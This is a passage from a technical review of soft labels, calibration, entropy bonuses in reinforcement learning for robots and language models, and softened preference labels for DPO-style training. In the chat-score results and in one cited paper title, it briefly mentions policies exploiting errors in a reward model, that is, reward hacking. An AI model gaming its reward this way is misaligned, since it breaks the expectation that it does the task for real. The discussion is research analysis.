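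### Hard labels that disagree

Sampled hard labels did about as well as soft ones, although each sampled label expresses complete certainty. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, give the short proof. Let q be the network's probabilities, p the human proportions, and e_y the hard label for class y. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is

q − e_y

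Averaged over labels drawn from p, this becomes q − p, which is exactly the gradient for the soft label.

Suppose people split 70/30 between "cat" and "dog" for a photo, and the network gives "cat" 0.6. The gradient on the "cat" logit is −0.4 when the sampled label is "cat" and 0.6 when it is "dog". The average is 0.7 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.1, which equals the gradient from training on the 70/30 split directly, 0.6 − 0.7. Sampling only adds noise, whose variance summed over the logits is 1 − Σ_k p_k², where p_k is the share of people who chose label k. This variance is 0.42 for this photo and zero for one that everybody labels the same way.

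The dataset as a whole has to express uncertainty, which it can do even when every individual label is confident. When confident annotators disagree, their votes provide the same training signal as a carefully stated probability, as long as nobody replaces those votes with the majority answer.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 8,000 of the CIFAR-10H images, and repeated each comparison ten times. The last column gives the rank correlation between the entropy of the network's predictions and the entropy of the human votes. It is higher when the network is less confident on the images that people disagree about more.

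| Labels | Cross-entropy with human proportions | Accuracy | Expected calibration error (ECE) | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.070 | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.060 | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 0.553 | 88.2% | 0.098 | 0.25 |
| Human soft labels | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.019 | 0.39 |
| Sampled hard labels | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.019 | 0.39 |

Label smoothing closed almost half the gap in cross-entropy between training on majority votes and training on human soft labels, but the network's uncertainty matched human uncertainty less well than it did without smoothing. Mixup had the worst calibration but the best accuracy, so this comparison gives no reason to pay for 51 votes per image if accuracy is the only goal.

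The equivalence holds on average, so the network has to see enough sampled labels. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each sampled label for 5 epochs before replacing it, cross-entropy rose from 0.503 to 0.546. It reached 0.669 when they kept each label for 50 epochs, which gave each image only four sampled labels over the whole run. A network that sees the same label long enough can memorize it and fail to learn how much people disagreed. With one vote per image, the network can learn the disagreement only by averaging over similar images, which Wei and colleagues assume it does.

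They also shuffled the human distributions among the images, and accuracy fell to 12%. This is a crude control because a shuffled label is usually for the wrong class. Shuffling only among images with the same majority answer would have isolated the value of knowing which images within a class are ambiguous. Peterson and colleagues' class averages come closer to that test.

### Fewer votes and corrected labels

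With only a few votes per image, sampling may work better than soft labels. To test this, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image from the full distributions. They also tried cycling through each image's votes in a fixed order, so that every vote appears once before any repeats. With 10 votes, cross-entropy was 0.579 for soft labels, 0.549 for sampling and 0.537 for cycling. A soft label built from a few votes is a rough estimate, and a network can fit the label's errors exactly. Training on the votes one at a time seems to make this harder, and the gain was larger for images whose few votes poorly matched the full distribution.

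The effect had the same direction at all four vote counts, but with only five runs per setting, no comparison is significant after correcting for the number of tests. Soft labels did worse with 50 votes (0.563) than with 25 (0.539). That difference is about as large as many of the gains, so I would not rely on the exact sizes of the gains.

Collecting many votes also corrects mistakes in the original labels, which could explain part of the gain that Peterson and colleagues found. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated this effect from that of the soft labels themselves, using handwritten digits. They asked 480 people, about six per image, to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether an image showed each of the ten digits. They trained three small networks on the resulting soft labels and on hard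 labels with the same top answer.

On images where the annotators disagreed, soft labels raised accuracy over these corrected hard labels by 0.9, 3.9 and 3.9 percentage points, so some benefit remains when both kinds of label include the same corrections. The majority-vote comparison by Gheibi and Ghazizadeh supports this for photographs, since soft labels gained 1.2 points over hard labels made from the same votes. Pavlovic and colleagues consider better calibration on difficult images and more consistent results between training runs more valuable than the gain in accuracy.

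Pavlovic and colleagues also collected new human labels for artificial digits that blend two numerals. The original soft labels came from a network, and people's top answer differed from the network's for about a third of the images. Networks learned the original labels easily, but this did not make them unsure about the same images as people.

### How much doubt to ask for

Researchers can also ask each person for a soft label directly instead of counting votes. In *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022) had about ten people per image set a slider for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. These labels were softer than CIFAR-10H's, with about 20% of the probability outside the top class instead of 5%.

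They then varied how many classes each label could include, keeping those with the highest slider values and dropping the rest. For 1,000 especially confusing images, they used separately collected labels that covered the top two classes. The table gives cross-entropy on test sets increasingly far from the training data.

| Classes per label | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CINIC-10 | ImageNet-Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
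| 2 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 1.32 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 1.30 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 1.26 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.40 | 1.60 |

Going from two classes to four helped only on the two distant sets and slightly hurt results on CIFAR-10. Using all ten classes made every result worse. People can probably say that a blurry deer might be a horse, but their slider settings for "ship" and "truck" are mostly noise, and together those settings take probability away from the plausible answers.

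A decomposition by Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, helps explain why the runner-up classes matter so much. Let p be the true distribution for an image, s the soft label, and y the class that the hard label names. Then

KL(p‖s) = p_y log(p_y/s_y) + (1 − p_y) log((1 − p_y)/(1 − s_y)) + (1 − p_y) KL(p_other‖s_other)

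where p_other and s_other are the distributions over the remaining classes, rescaled to sum to 1. The first two terms depend only on the confidence in y, and the last depends only on how the label divides the rest.

If a photo's true probabilities are 0.7 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.05 spread over the other eight classes, a smoothed label with 0.91 on "cat" has a KL divergence of 0.60 nats from them. Lowering the probability of "cat" to 0.7 removes 0.18 nats. Uniform smoothing can't remove the other 0.42 because it gives "dog" the same probability as unlikely classes such as "ship".

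Sugiyama and Uchida assigned a probability of 0.9 to the hard label and gave the remaining 0.1 to the one or two most likely alternatives. On eight small datasets, this gave better accuracy than label smoothing with the same confidence. However, a neural network simulated the true distributions, so the alternatives were always correct, whereas real annotators would sometimes name the wrong ones.

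Uniform smoothing can capture much of the benefit of human labels when training data are scarce. With 80 images per class, Sucholutsky and colleagues measured a cross-entropy of 1.80 for hard labels, 1.67 for CIFAR-10H and 1.71 for the stronger of two levels of smoothing. Labels based on how typical each image is of its class scored 2.10, worse than hard labels, even though they came from about 35 people per image. These labels spread the remaining probability evenly across the other classes, so they did not show which of those were plausible.

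### Disagreement about language

People disagree more when labeling sentences than when labeling photos, and often for better reasons. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) cites research showing that annotators' demographics affect their politeness ratings, and argues that in such cases a distribution of votes is a more accurate target than the majority answer.

Standard calibration measures can penalize a model for learning the distribution of human labels. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) gives the example of people who split 62/25/13 on whether one sentence follows from another. A model that assigns probability 0.62 to the most common answer matches the share of people who chose it. But on a set of such items, the model's top answer would always agree with the majority, so its ECE against majority labels would be 0.38 and it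 would look badly underconfident.

In Dogah's comparison, fitting the temperature to human answers instead of hard labels improved the Brier score by an average of 0.079 for sentence pairs but only 0.003 for images. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method than temperature scaling, left similar gaps.

Respecting disagreement explains only part of the improvement for text. The better temperature came from half of the test set, whose sentence pairs are unusually ambiguous, so it could also correct for overconfidence on harder inputs. In five of the six text comparisons, it lowered ECE even when measured against the majority labels. Fitting one temperature takes far fewer annotations than relabelling a training set, but it can't teach a model which sentences people disagree about.

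### Costs and choice of annotators

Peterson and colleagues paid $1.50 for 200 judgments and collected 51 judgments per image, which comes to about 38 cents per image and $3,900 for the whole dataset before fees. At that rate, which paid workers only about $6 an hour, a million images would cost about $380,000. Collecting extra judgments only for images where people are likely to disagree would be cheaper, since about 30% of the images account for most of the uncertainty. Pavlovic and colleagues used six judgments per image, which suggests that 51 may be more than necessary.

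CIFAR-10 is also a favorable case because its images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Peterson and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, since people rarely disagree about sharp photos of distinct objects. Human soft labels for such photos would be almost identical to hard labels, and a network trained on them could be just as overconfident on blurry images later as one trained on hard labels.

Votes also can't reveal a mistake that all the annotators share. If everyone in a group misreads an expression from another dialect in the same way, the label will be confident and wrong, and collecting more votes from that group won't help. Both of Dogah's datasets came from English-speaking annotators, so a model calibrated to them could still be overconfident about how other people would answer.

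## Entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning

Labels and teachers give the learner a distribution to copy, while a reward only scores its actions. For a fixed reward, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one. But a deterministic policy has no alternative actions to use if the reward is slightly wrong or the environment changes. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning keeps the original reward and adds a bonus for the entropy of the policy's action distribution.

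### Reward plus entropy

At each step t, the policy π observes a state s_t and picks an action a_t. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the expected sum of rewards. The maximum-entropy objective adds a term for each step:

J(π) = E[Σ_t (r(s_t, a_t) + τ H(π(·|s_t)))]

Here H is the entropy of the policy's choice in that state, and the temperature τ sets how much entropy counts.

For a one-step choice with an entropy bonus of weight τ, the best policy is the softmax of the rewards divided by τ. With rewards of 2 and 1 and τ = 1, it picks the better option 73% of the time. In longer tasks, the same formula applies with long-run value in place of immediate reward. The policy can therefore be nearly deterministic where a mistake would lose a lot of reward and more random elsewhere.

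### A worst case over rewards

Researchers had long suspected that policies trained with an entropy bonus cope better with unexpected conditions. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proved a version of this by showing that reward plus entropy equals the worst-case reward over a particular set of altered rewards.

The proof treats training as a game, much like Grünwald and Dawid's theorem about forecasts. The policy moves first. An adversary then sees the policy and lowers the reward of each option k by an amount d_k, which can be negative. For a one-step choice with τ = 1, the adversary has to satisfy

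log Σ_k exp(d_k) ≤ ε

where ε is its budget. Because of the exponential, large cuts use up the budget quickly, while raising a reward frees some of it.

The adversary wants the largest average cut, Σ_k q_k d_k, where q_k is the probability that the policy picks option k. The best choice makes exp(d_k) proportional to q_k, so d_k = ε + log q_k. Options that the policy picks often lose the most. The average cut is then ε − H(q), which leaves the policy with

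Σ_k q_k r_k + H(q) − ε

Since ε is constant, the policy with the best worst-case reward is the one that maximizes reward plus entropy. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proved a similar result for a wider class of penalties on the policy.

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the theorem with a two-armed bandit, a one-step choice between two levers, with rewards of 2 and 1. With a budget of log 2, exp(d_1) + exp(d_2) can be at most 2. Leaving both rewards unchanged already uses the whole budget, because exp(0) + exp(0) = 2, so the adversary can lower one reward only by raising the other.

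A greedy policy always pulls the first arm. The adversary can raise the second arm's reward without limit, since the policy never collects it, and can thereby bring exp(d_1) arbitrarily close to 2. The first arm's reward then falls by nearly log 2, or about 0.69, so the greedy policy earns about 1.31.

The softmax policy pulls the arms with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. The adversary's best cuts to the arms' rewards of 2 and 1 are log(2 × 0.731) = 0.38 and log(2 × 0.269) = −0.62, so the policy receives 1.62 whichever arm it pulls.

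| Policy | Chance of the first arm | Reward as specified | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.73 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The softmax policy loses 0.27 if the rewards are right and gains 0.31 in the worst case. The adversary cannot hurt the uniform policy, but that policy does worse than the softmax policy in both cases. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) explains why the two altered rewards are equal. In general, the adversary's best move against the optimal policy leaves that policy indifferent between its actions.

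### What the theorem does not cover

The protection covers only fairly small errors. With K options, temperature τ and a budget just large enough to include the original rewards, the adversary can lower a single reward by at most τ log K. Suppose two answers are both worth 1, but a faulty reward model gives one of them a 6. At τ = 1, the softmax policy picks the overrated answer 99% of the time. Raising τ to 5 reduces this to 73%, but the policy then picks an answer that really is one point better than the other only 55% of the time.

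It was also unclear at first whether more entropy means more robustness. Eysenbach and Levine were surprised when their plots suggested that the set of altered rewards shrinks as the temperature rises. Brekelmans and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty for departing from the uniform policy. The two objectives differ only by the constant τ log K, so they lead to the same policy, but they describe different sets. If the budget is zero, the adversary can't lower any reward, and the set excludes the original rewards. If τ log K is added to the budget, the set includes them and grows with the temperature.

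Robustness to changes in the environment is harder to get. Eysenbach and Levine prove it only for a policy trained on a different, pessimistic reward. For a task of n steps, this is

(1/n) log r + (entropy of the next state)

The logarithm flattens the reward, so a tenfold increase adds only 2.3 before the division by n. The second term favors situations that are already unpredictable, where an adversary can do less additional harm. The original reward must be positive, and computing the second term requires knowing how the environment behaves, unless the environment is equally noisy everywhere. Adding an entropy bonus directly to the original reward gives a guarantee about a different reward.

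The guaranteed set of disturbances is at least as large as the policy's entropy, so a small bonus may guarantee very little. The set is also unusual. In one worked example, an adversary pushes an object that moves with random noise off course, and the guarantee covers this only if the adversary also makes the motion noisier. The disturbance budget is an average over the states the policy visits, so two policies may face different disturbances. Eysenbach and Levine leave open how their set relates to those normally used in robust control, and note that the policies may not be robust to those.

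Maximum-entropy training on a suitable reward can help when a designer has several candidate rewards and doesn't know which is right. Eysenbach and Levine tested this on ten bandit problems, each with five arms and five candidate rewards. Among the rewards whose set of alterations included all five candidates, they searched for the one that gave the best guarantee. The resulting policy earned 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing at random and 56% for a greedy policy trained on the lowest candidate reward for each arm. The greedy policy did poorly because it still relied on a single arm.

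### Robots and moved obstacles

Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots with and without an entropy bonus, including an arm that pushes a puck to a goal. After training, they put a barrier across the usual route. The policy trained without a bonus had learned one route and almost always hit the barrier. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes, and often took one that was still open.

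Another test moved the puck partway through the task. All the policies did well when the puck was not moved, but only the one trained with the largest entropy bonus handled larger disturbances. A large bonus was also needed to do well when the masses of the robots' parts were changed. With it, maximum-entropy training did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness.

The hardest test involved putting a peg into a hole. For each policy, a search algorithm looked for the worst place to move the hole within a given distance. Both policies almost always succeeded when the hole moved only a little. At 1.5 and 2 centimeters, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, and beyond that both failed. The entropy bonus therefore slightly extended the range of shifts the policy could handle.

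Adding noise to an ordinary policy doesn't have the same effect as maximum-entropy training. In a navigation task, the agent had to pass close to costly areas before reaching open space. The maximum-entropy policy was nearly deterministic near the costly areas and more random in the open space, so it often got around a new obstacle there. The ordinary policy always hit the obstacle. With random noise added to its actions, it sometimes got past, but it also strayed into the costly areas because the noise was uniform, a drawback shared with label smoothing.

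In the experiment on altered rewards, both kinds of policy earned high ordinary rewards on four standard control tasks, but only the maximum-entropy policy did well under the worst-case reward. That reward is r − log π, and its average is the ordinary reward plus the policy's entropy, so the test scored the policies on almost the same objective that the maximum-entropy policy was trained on. The result confirms that the algorithm works, but gives little evidence about mistakes that people make when they design rewards. The tests with barriers and pegs are better evidence because the disturbances did not come from the theory.

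### Why plain bonuses work poorly in language models

A language model's actions are tokens, which it picks from a vocabulary of about 150,000, often thousands of times per answer. In mathematics and programming, the usual reward is 1 if an automatic checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise.

Training on such rewards makes models very confident. *TRE* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026) found that the average probability of the top token rose to about 0.99 on mathematics problems. Researchers call this entropy collapse. The model's answers become nearly identical, so it rarely finds better ones to learn from. An entropy bonus seems like an obvious remedy.

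In practice, an entropy bonus that helps is hard to find. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. It averaged 44.5% on five mathematics benchmarks with a bonus of strength 0.001, and 44.2% without a bonus. With a strength of 0.005, its predictions became almost uniform over the whole vocabulary within 40 training steps, and its answers turned into gibberish.

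Other groups had similar trouble with entropy bonuses. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), a plain entropy bonus did poorly on many tasks and often made the text incoherent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, reports alternating between collapse and incoherence, because a bonus strength that worked at step 50 was too weak or too strong a few hundred steps later. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposes adjusting the strength during training. However, the overview *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites strong results both with and without entropy bonuses.

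The entropy explosion is probably a failure of the training process, since the objective doesn't favor a near-uniform model. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the largest possible entropy per token is log 150,000, or 11.9, so at a strength of 0.005 the bonus is at most 0.06. A model would get more reward than that by solving one problem in ten. These training methods compare several answers to the same problem and reinforce the better ones. Once every answer is gibberish, all of them score zero and the comparison provides no training signal, so only the bonus still changes the model.

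The size of the vocabulary explains how a model can get there. *SAGE* (2026) derives the ideal policy for an entropy bonus of strength τ combined with a KL penalty of strength λ that keeps the policy close to a reference model:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(λ/(τ+λ)) × exp(r(y)/(τ+λ))

The bonus raises the reference model's probabilities to a power below 1, which flattens all of them regardless of whether an option makes sense.

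In a single token choice where the rewards don't differ, suppose the reference model gives 0.99 to a sensible token and divides the other 0.01 evenly among 100,000 bad ones. If the bonus is a ninth as strong as the penalty, the power applied to the reference probabilities is 0.9, and the bad tokens' total share rises from 1% to about 5%. If the two are equally strong, the power is 0.5 and the share rises to 97%, because there are so many bad tokens, even though each is still very unlikely.

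*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) adds that the logarithm in the entropy formula gives extra weight to tiny probabilities, which pushes the policy towards a uniform distribution. The robots did not have this problem, because they had only a few joints to control and could often recover from a poor movement.

### Short answers and long ones

Long answers give the model more chances to pick a bad token. If each token has a probability e of being bad, the chance of getting through T tokens without one is (1 − e)^T. For e = 0.001, that is 60% for 512 tokens but only 0.03% for 8,192. Models can sometimes recover from a bad token, so the chance of a good answer probably falls less steeply than this.

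Huang and colleagues tested this by varying the maximum answer length for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, bonuses of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy at 512 tokens. At 4,096 tokens and above, every bonus they tried reduced accuracy. The pattern was similar on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an equation that combines given numbers to reach a target. Mild bonuses helped with a limit of 32 tokens, but not with 512. A bonus of 0.01 reduced accuracy at 512 tokens from 64% to about zero.

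They then tried a bonus that rewards entropy only among plausible tokens, defined as the smallest set of tokens that together have 99% of the probability. The table compares it with a plain entropy bonus, both at a strength of 0.001. The chat score comes from a reward model.

| Model and task | No bonus | Plain bonus | Plausible tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 57.0% | 56.6% | 58.3% |
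| 1.5B, Countdown | 64.1% | 63.2% | 67.0% |
| 1.5B, chat score | 3.24 | 3.19 | 3.88 |
| 7B, mathematics | 73.5% | 73.7% | 74.3% |
| 7B, Countdown | 72.4% | 72.6% | 75.3% |
| 7B, chat score | 2.88 | 2.87 | 3.03 |

The plain bonus lowered results in four of the six cases, though by less than a percentage point or a few hundredths of the chat score. Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens improved results in every case. The gains in chat scores are hard to interpret because the same reward model was used in training, so the policy may have found more of the reward model's errors. The gains on the other two tasks are smaller but more trustworthy because a program can check the answers.

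Huang and colleagues also tried penalizing the top token's probability directly, regardless of which other tokens became more likely. With the smaller model, this did worse than no bonus on all three tasks and reduced Countdown accuracy to 60.8%, so lowering confidence in the top token was not useful in itself.

Jiang and colleagues restrict the bonus further. They apply it only to plausible tokens, and only at the positions where the model is most uncertain, often at words such as "then" that steer the reasoning. They also keep entropy close to its initial level instead of maximizing it. The average score rose from 44.2% without a bonus to 46.1%. When they scored the most common of many answers to each problem, it rose from 48.7% to 54.6%. Keeping entropy near its initial level mattered most. Without this, entropy rose too far even at a bonus strength of 0.0001, and the average score fell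 to 30.6%.

### An entropy floor and unfamiliar questions

These language-model experiments mostly tested problems similar to the training problems, so they show whether entropy helps a model learn but not whether it helps under shift. In *Entropy Regularizing Activation*, however, Kang, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with ERA, a method designed to keep entropy above a floor, and tested it on three benchmarks of mostly non-mathematical questions: ARC-C (school science), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (exams in many subjects). On average, ERA outperformed ordinary training by 16.9%.

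This gain is probably relative, like the others the paper reports, so an accuracy of 40% would rise to about 47%. On six mathematics benchmarks, the average rose from 45.7% to 50.2%, a relative gain of 9.8%. The gain was larger on unfamiliar questions, just as human labels helped more on more distant test sets. But the larger gain comes from one model and three benchmarks, and the benchmarks differ in more than their distance from the training data.

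ERA isn't evidence for plain entropy bonuses either, because it adds no bonus to the objective. The model produces its answers as usual. If an answer did better than average but the model's entropy was too low, the training update treats the answer as if it came from a sharper version of the model, with all logits doubled. ERA measures entropy only on the most uncertain fifth of the tokens, so the model can stay almost certain about the rest.

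Oddly, sharpening the probabilities in this way raises entropy. If the model gives two good tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, doubling the logits changes these to 0.94 and 0.06. Reinforcing a token raises its logit in proportion to one minus its probability. That factor falls from 0.20 to 0.06 for the common token and rises from 0.80 to 0.94 for the rare one, so rare tokens that lead to good answers gain probability. Bad tokens don't get the same boost, because the method changes the update only for answers that did better than average.

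ERA may help on unfamiliar questions because the model learns several working approaches, as the robot learned several routes to the goal. Kang and colleagues suggest that exploration leads to more general skills, but they did not test whether variety in the answers explains the gain. On these questions, they compared ERA only with ordinary training, so it is unclear whether other ways of controlling entropy would work equally well.

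### Penalizing entropy instead

The term "entropy regularization" can also mean an entropy penalty, the opposite of a bonus. *Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) adds the model's entropy to a loss that training minimizes, so its gains are evidence for sharpening.

Researchers have studied models that learn from one worked solution per problem, although many other solutions would also be correct. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model assigns to the solution shown, not on how it divides the remaining probability between correct and incorrect alternatives.

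They give an example with three possible answers, of which the first two are correct. Each training solution is equally likely to use either correct answer. A good model gives the three answers probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. A second model has memorized which answer appeared for each training problem, and gives 5/8 to that answer, 1/8 to the other correct one and 1/4 to the wrong one. Its cross-entropy on the training problems is 0.47, compared with 0.69 for the good model, so ordinary training favors the memorizing model even though it is wrong a quarter of the time. The memorizing model has higher entropy, 0.90 compared with 0.69, so adding the entropy to the loss with a weight above about 1.08 gives the good model the lower loss.

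The penalty improved accuracy in all three of their main experiments:

| Model and task | No penalty | Best penalty tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 49.1% | 58.2% (weight 8) |
| 1.5B, short Python programs (MBPP) | 52.7% | 57.1% (weight 1) |
| 7B, competition mathematics (MATH) | 42.0% | 47.2% (weight 4) |

More sharpening did not always improve accuracy, which fell back to 53.8% on the programming task at a weight of 6. The gains in mathematics mostly disappeared when the training data contained final answers without the reasoning, which fits the explanation that the penalty helps when there are many ways to reach a correct answer.

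The baseline for the 7B model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is surprisingly low. Huang and colleagues found that the same model scored 71.4% on MATH before any further training. The two groups tested it differently, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that training on the worked solutions made the model worse and that the entropy penalty prevented part of the damage.

The penalty and the restricted bonuses are compatible, since both keep probability away from bad tokens. But the restricted bonuses are meant to keep several good alternatives likely, whereas the penalty is lowest when the model settles on one. Dhanakshirur and colleagues measured only single-answer accuracy and did not test unfamiliar kinds of problems. A model with lower entropy might gain less from taking a vote among many answers, which is where Jiang and colleagues saw their largest improvement from keeping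 entropy up.

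## Softer preference labels and smaller rewards for language models

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether a summary is good or a reply is helpful. Rewards for summaries and replies therefore usually come from comparisons between pairs of them. A comparison records a slight preference the same way as an obvious one. Developers can make this signal less confident by softening the labels, limiting the rewards that a model learns from them, or reducing how far those rewards move the policy.

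### From comparisons to a policy

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model to score answers. Training uses the Bradley-Terry probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid function, and minimizes the average of

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

where w is the preferred answer in a pair and l the other one. This is the cross-entropy for two classes with a hard label.

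The policy π then starts as a copy of a reference model π_ref and maximizes its average reward minus λ KL(π‖π_ref), where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. The solution is the *SAGE* formula without the entropy bonus:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/λ)

Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the best policy gives them 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With λ = 2, it gives them 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35.

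Dividing all rewards by c has the same effect as multiplying λ by c, since both turn the exponent into r(y)/(cλ).

Some algorithms cancel this scaling. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt and converts each reward to

(r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

as Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, describe it, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and so do rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Shrinking the rewards then has no effect, and any KL penalty outside this formula keeps the same weight relative to them. Fu and colleagues also use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm. Their version subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalizing, so the proportion between the two survives.

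### Why a plain comparison is an extreme signal

If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite reward gap. The best policy then never produces B, however large λ is, because infinity divided by λ is still infinity. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) credits this observation to Azar and colleagues.

Most datasets contain only one or a few votes per pair, so nearly every preference looks unanimous. If 73% of people would choose A over B, the correct reward gap between them is 1. But if the only recorded vote is for A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. It is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. A reward model may still learn moderate gaps, because it has to fit many similar pairs at once and training stops early.

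Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. Solving the formula for the best policy for the reward gives

r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + constant

The constant is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the gap between two answers. Substituting this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that depends only on the policy:

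−log σ(λ log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − λ log[π(l)/π_ref(l)])

Fisch and colleagues studied the case where each answer occurs in only one pair and the policy is flexible enough to fit every pair. Every minimum of the loss then gives the rejected answers zero probability. A larger λ can slow the approach to this result but can't change it. The preferred answers must keep some probability, but nearly all the rest can go to answers that never appeared in the data.

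They illustrate this with a simple model that ignores word order. Suppose "the movie was great" is preferred to "the movie was dull". Training raises the probability of "great" and lowers that of "dull". If training continues long enough, the model's most probable four-word text becomes "great great great great". Real training stops earlier, but researchers have still observed DPO lowering the probability of preferred answers.

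### Smoothing the comparisons

With two classes, label smoothing gives the recorded winner a target of 1 − e and the loser a target of e. (In the notation used for images, a = 2e.) For a reward gap g, the loss becomes

−(1 − e) log σ(g) − e log σ(−g)

As with smoothed image labels, this is lowest when the predicted probability matches the target, so the best gap is

g = log((1 − e)/e)

or about 2.2 at e = 0.1 and 4.6 at e = 0.01.

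How much this restrains the policy depends on λ. In DPO, a gap of 2.2 means that the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of 9 if λ = 1, but by a factor of 3.5 billion if λ = 0.1. A smoothed label therefore still allows large changes when the penalty is weak, although the larger change is only 0.11 nats per token if it is spread over 200 tokens.

Smoothing also sets the same target for every pair, whether the preference is strong or slight. Suppose that A is preferred to B and B to C in the data. At e = 0.1, the target gap for each pair is 2.2, so the gap between A and C is 4.4. Adding a pair in which A is preferred to C should increase confidence that A is better, but it shrinks the gap between them to 3.3, because the new pair's target is also 2.2. Fisch and colleagues point out the same flaw in identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO that aims for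 a fixed gap in every pair.

Conservative DPO applies the smoothed loss to DPO's implicit rewards. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a rival for data in which a known share e of the comparisons is flipped at random. Writing L(w, l) for the DPO loss, they minimize

[(1 − e) L(w, l) − e L(l, w)] / (1 − 2e)

This loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the DPO loss on clean data. At a flip rate of e = 0.1, it gives the recorded winner a weight of 1.125 and the loser a weight of −0.125. The correction therefore sharpens the label, like the negative smoothing that Wei and colleagues recommend for noisy image labels.

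The table shows how strongly each method pushes the two answers apart at e = 0.1. A negative number means training moves them closer together.

| Current gap | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 |

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods by training GPT-2 Large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped 40% of the 10,000 training comparisons. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.99 for robust DPO, which matched DPO trained on clean data. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies, with Llama 2 7B and e = 0.1, conservative DPO again did worse than DPO, and robust DPO did better.

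Smoothing did help in the experiments that trained a separate reward model on the flipped movie comparisons and then used PPO. The average reward was 0.78 with hard labels, 0.87 with smoothed labels and 0.94 with sharpened labels. The same smoothing was harmful in the other training method, where sharpening also did best.

The setup of these experiments gives the sharpened loss an advantage, because the flips on movie reviews were random and the researchers knew how common they were. Real annotators, by contrast, disagree mostly about close calls. The sharpened loss has no lower limit for a single pair, so a network that memorizes individual comparisons can become even more overconfident than one trained with DPO. All of this concerns wrong labels rather than unfamiliar prompts or answers.

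### Labels that record the strength of a preference

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) replaces the uniform e with an AI rater's probability p for each pair of answers. Conservative DPO then stops widening the gap between two answers once the policy's implicit preference matches p.

Softer labels helped in one test of distribution shift. Models were trained on everyday plans, such as the steps for seeing a movie, written by people and by PaLM 2-L. DPO identified the better plan in 94.0% of new pairs from these sources, but in only 61.6% of pairs that included a plan by GPT-4 and 66.3% of pairs that included one by GPT-3.5. Conservative DPO, which softens the preference labels, had the best average accuracy over the three sets.

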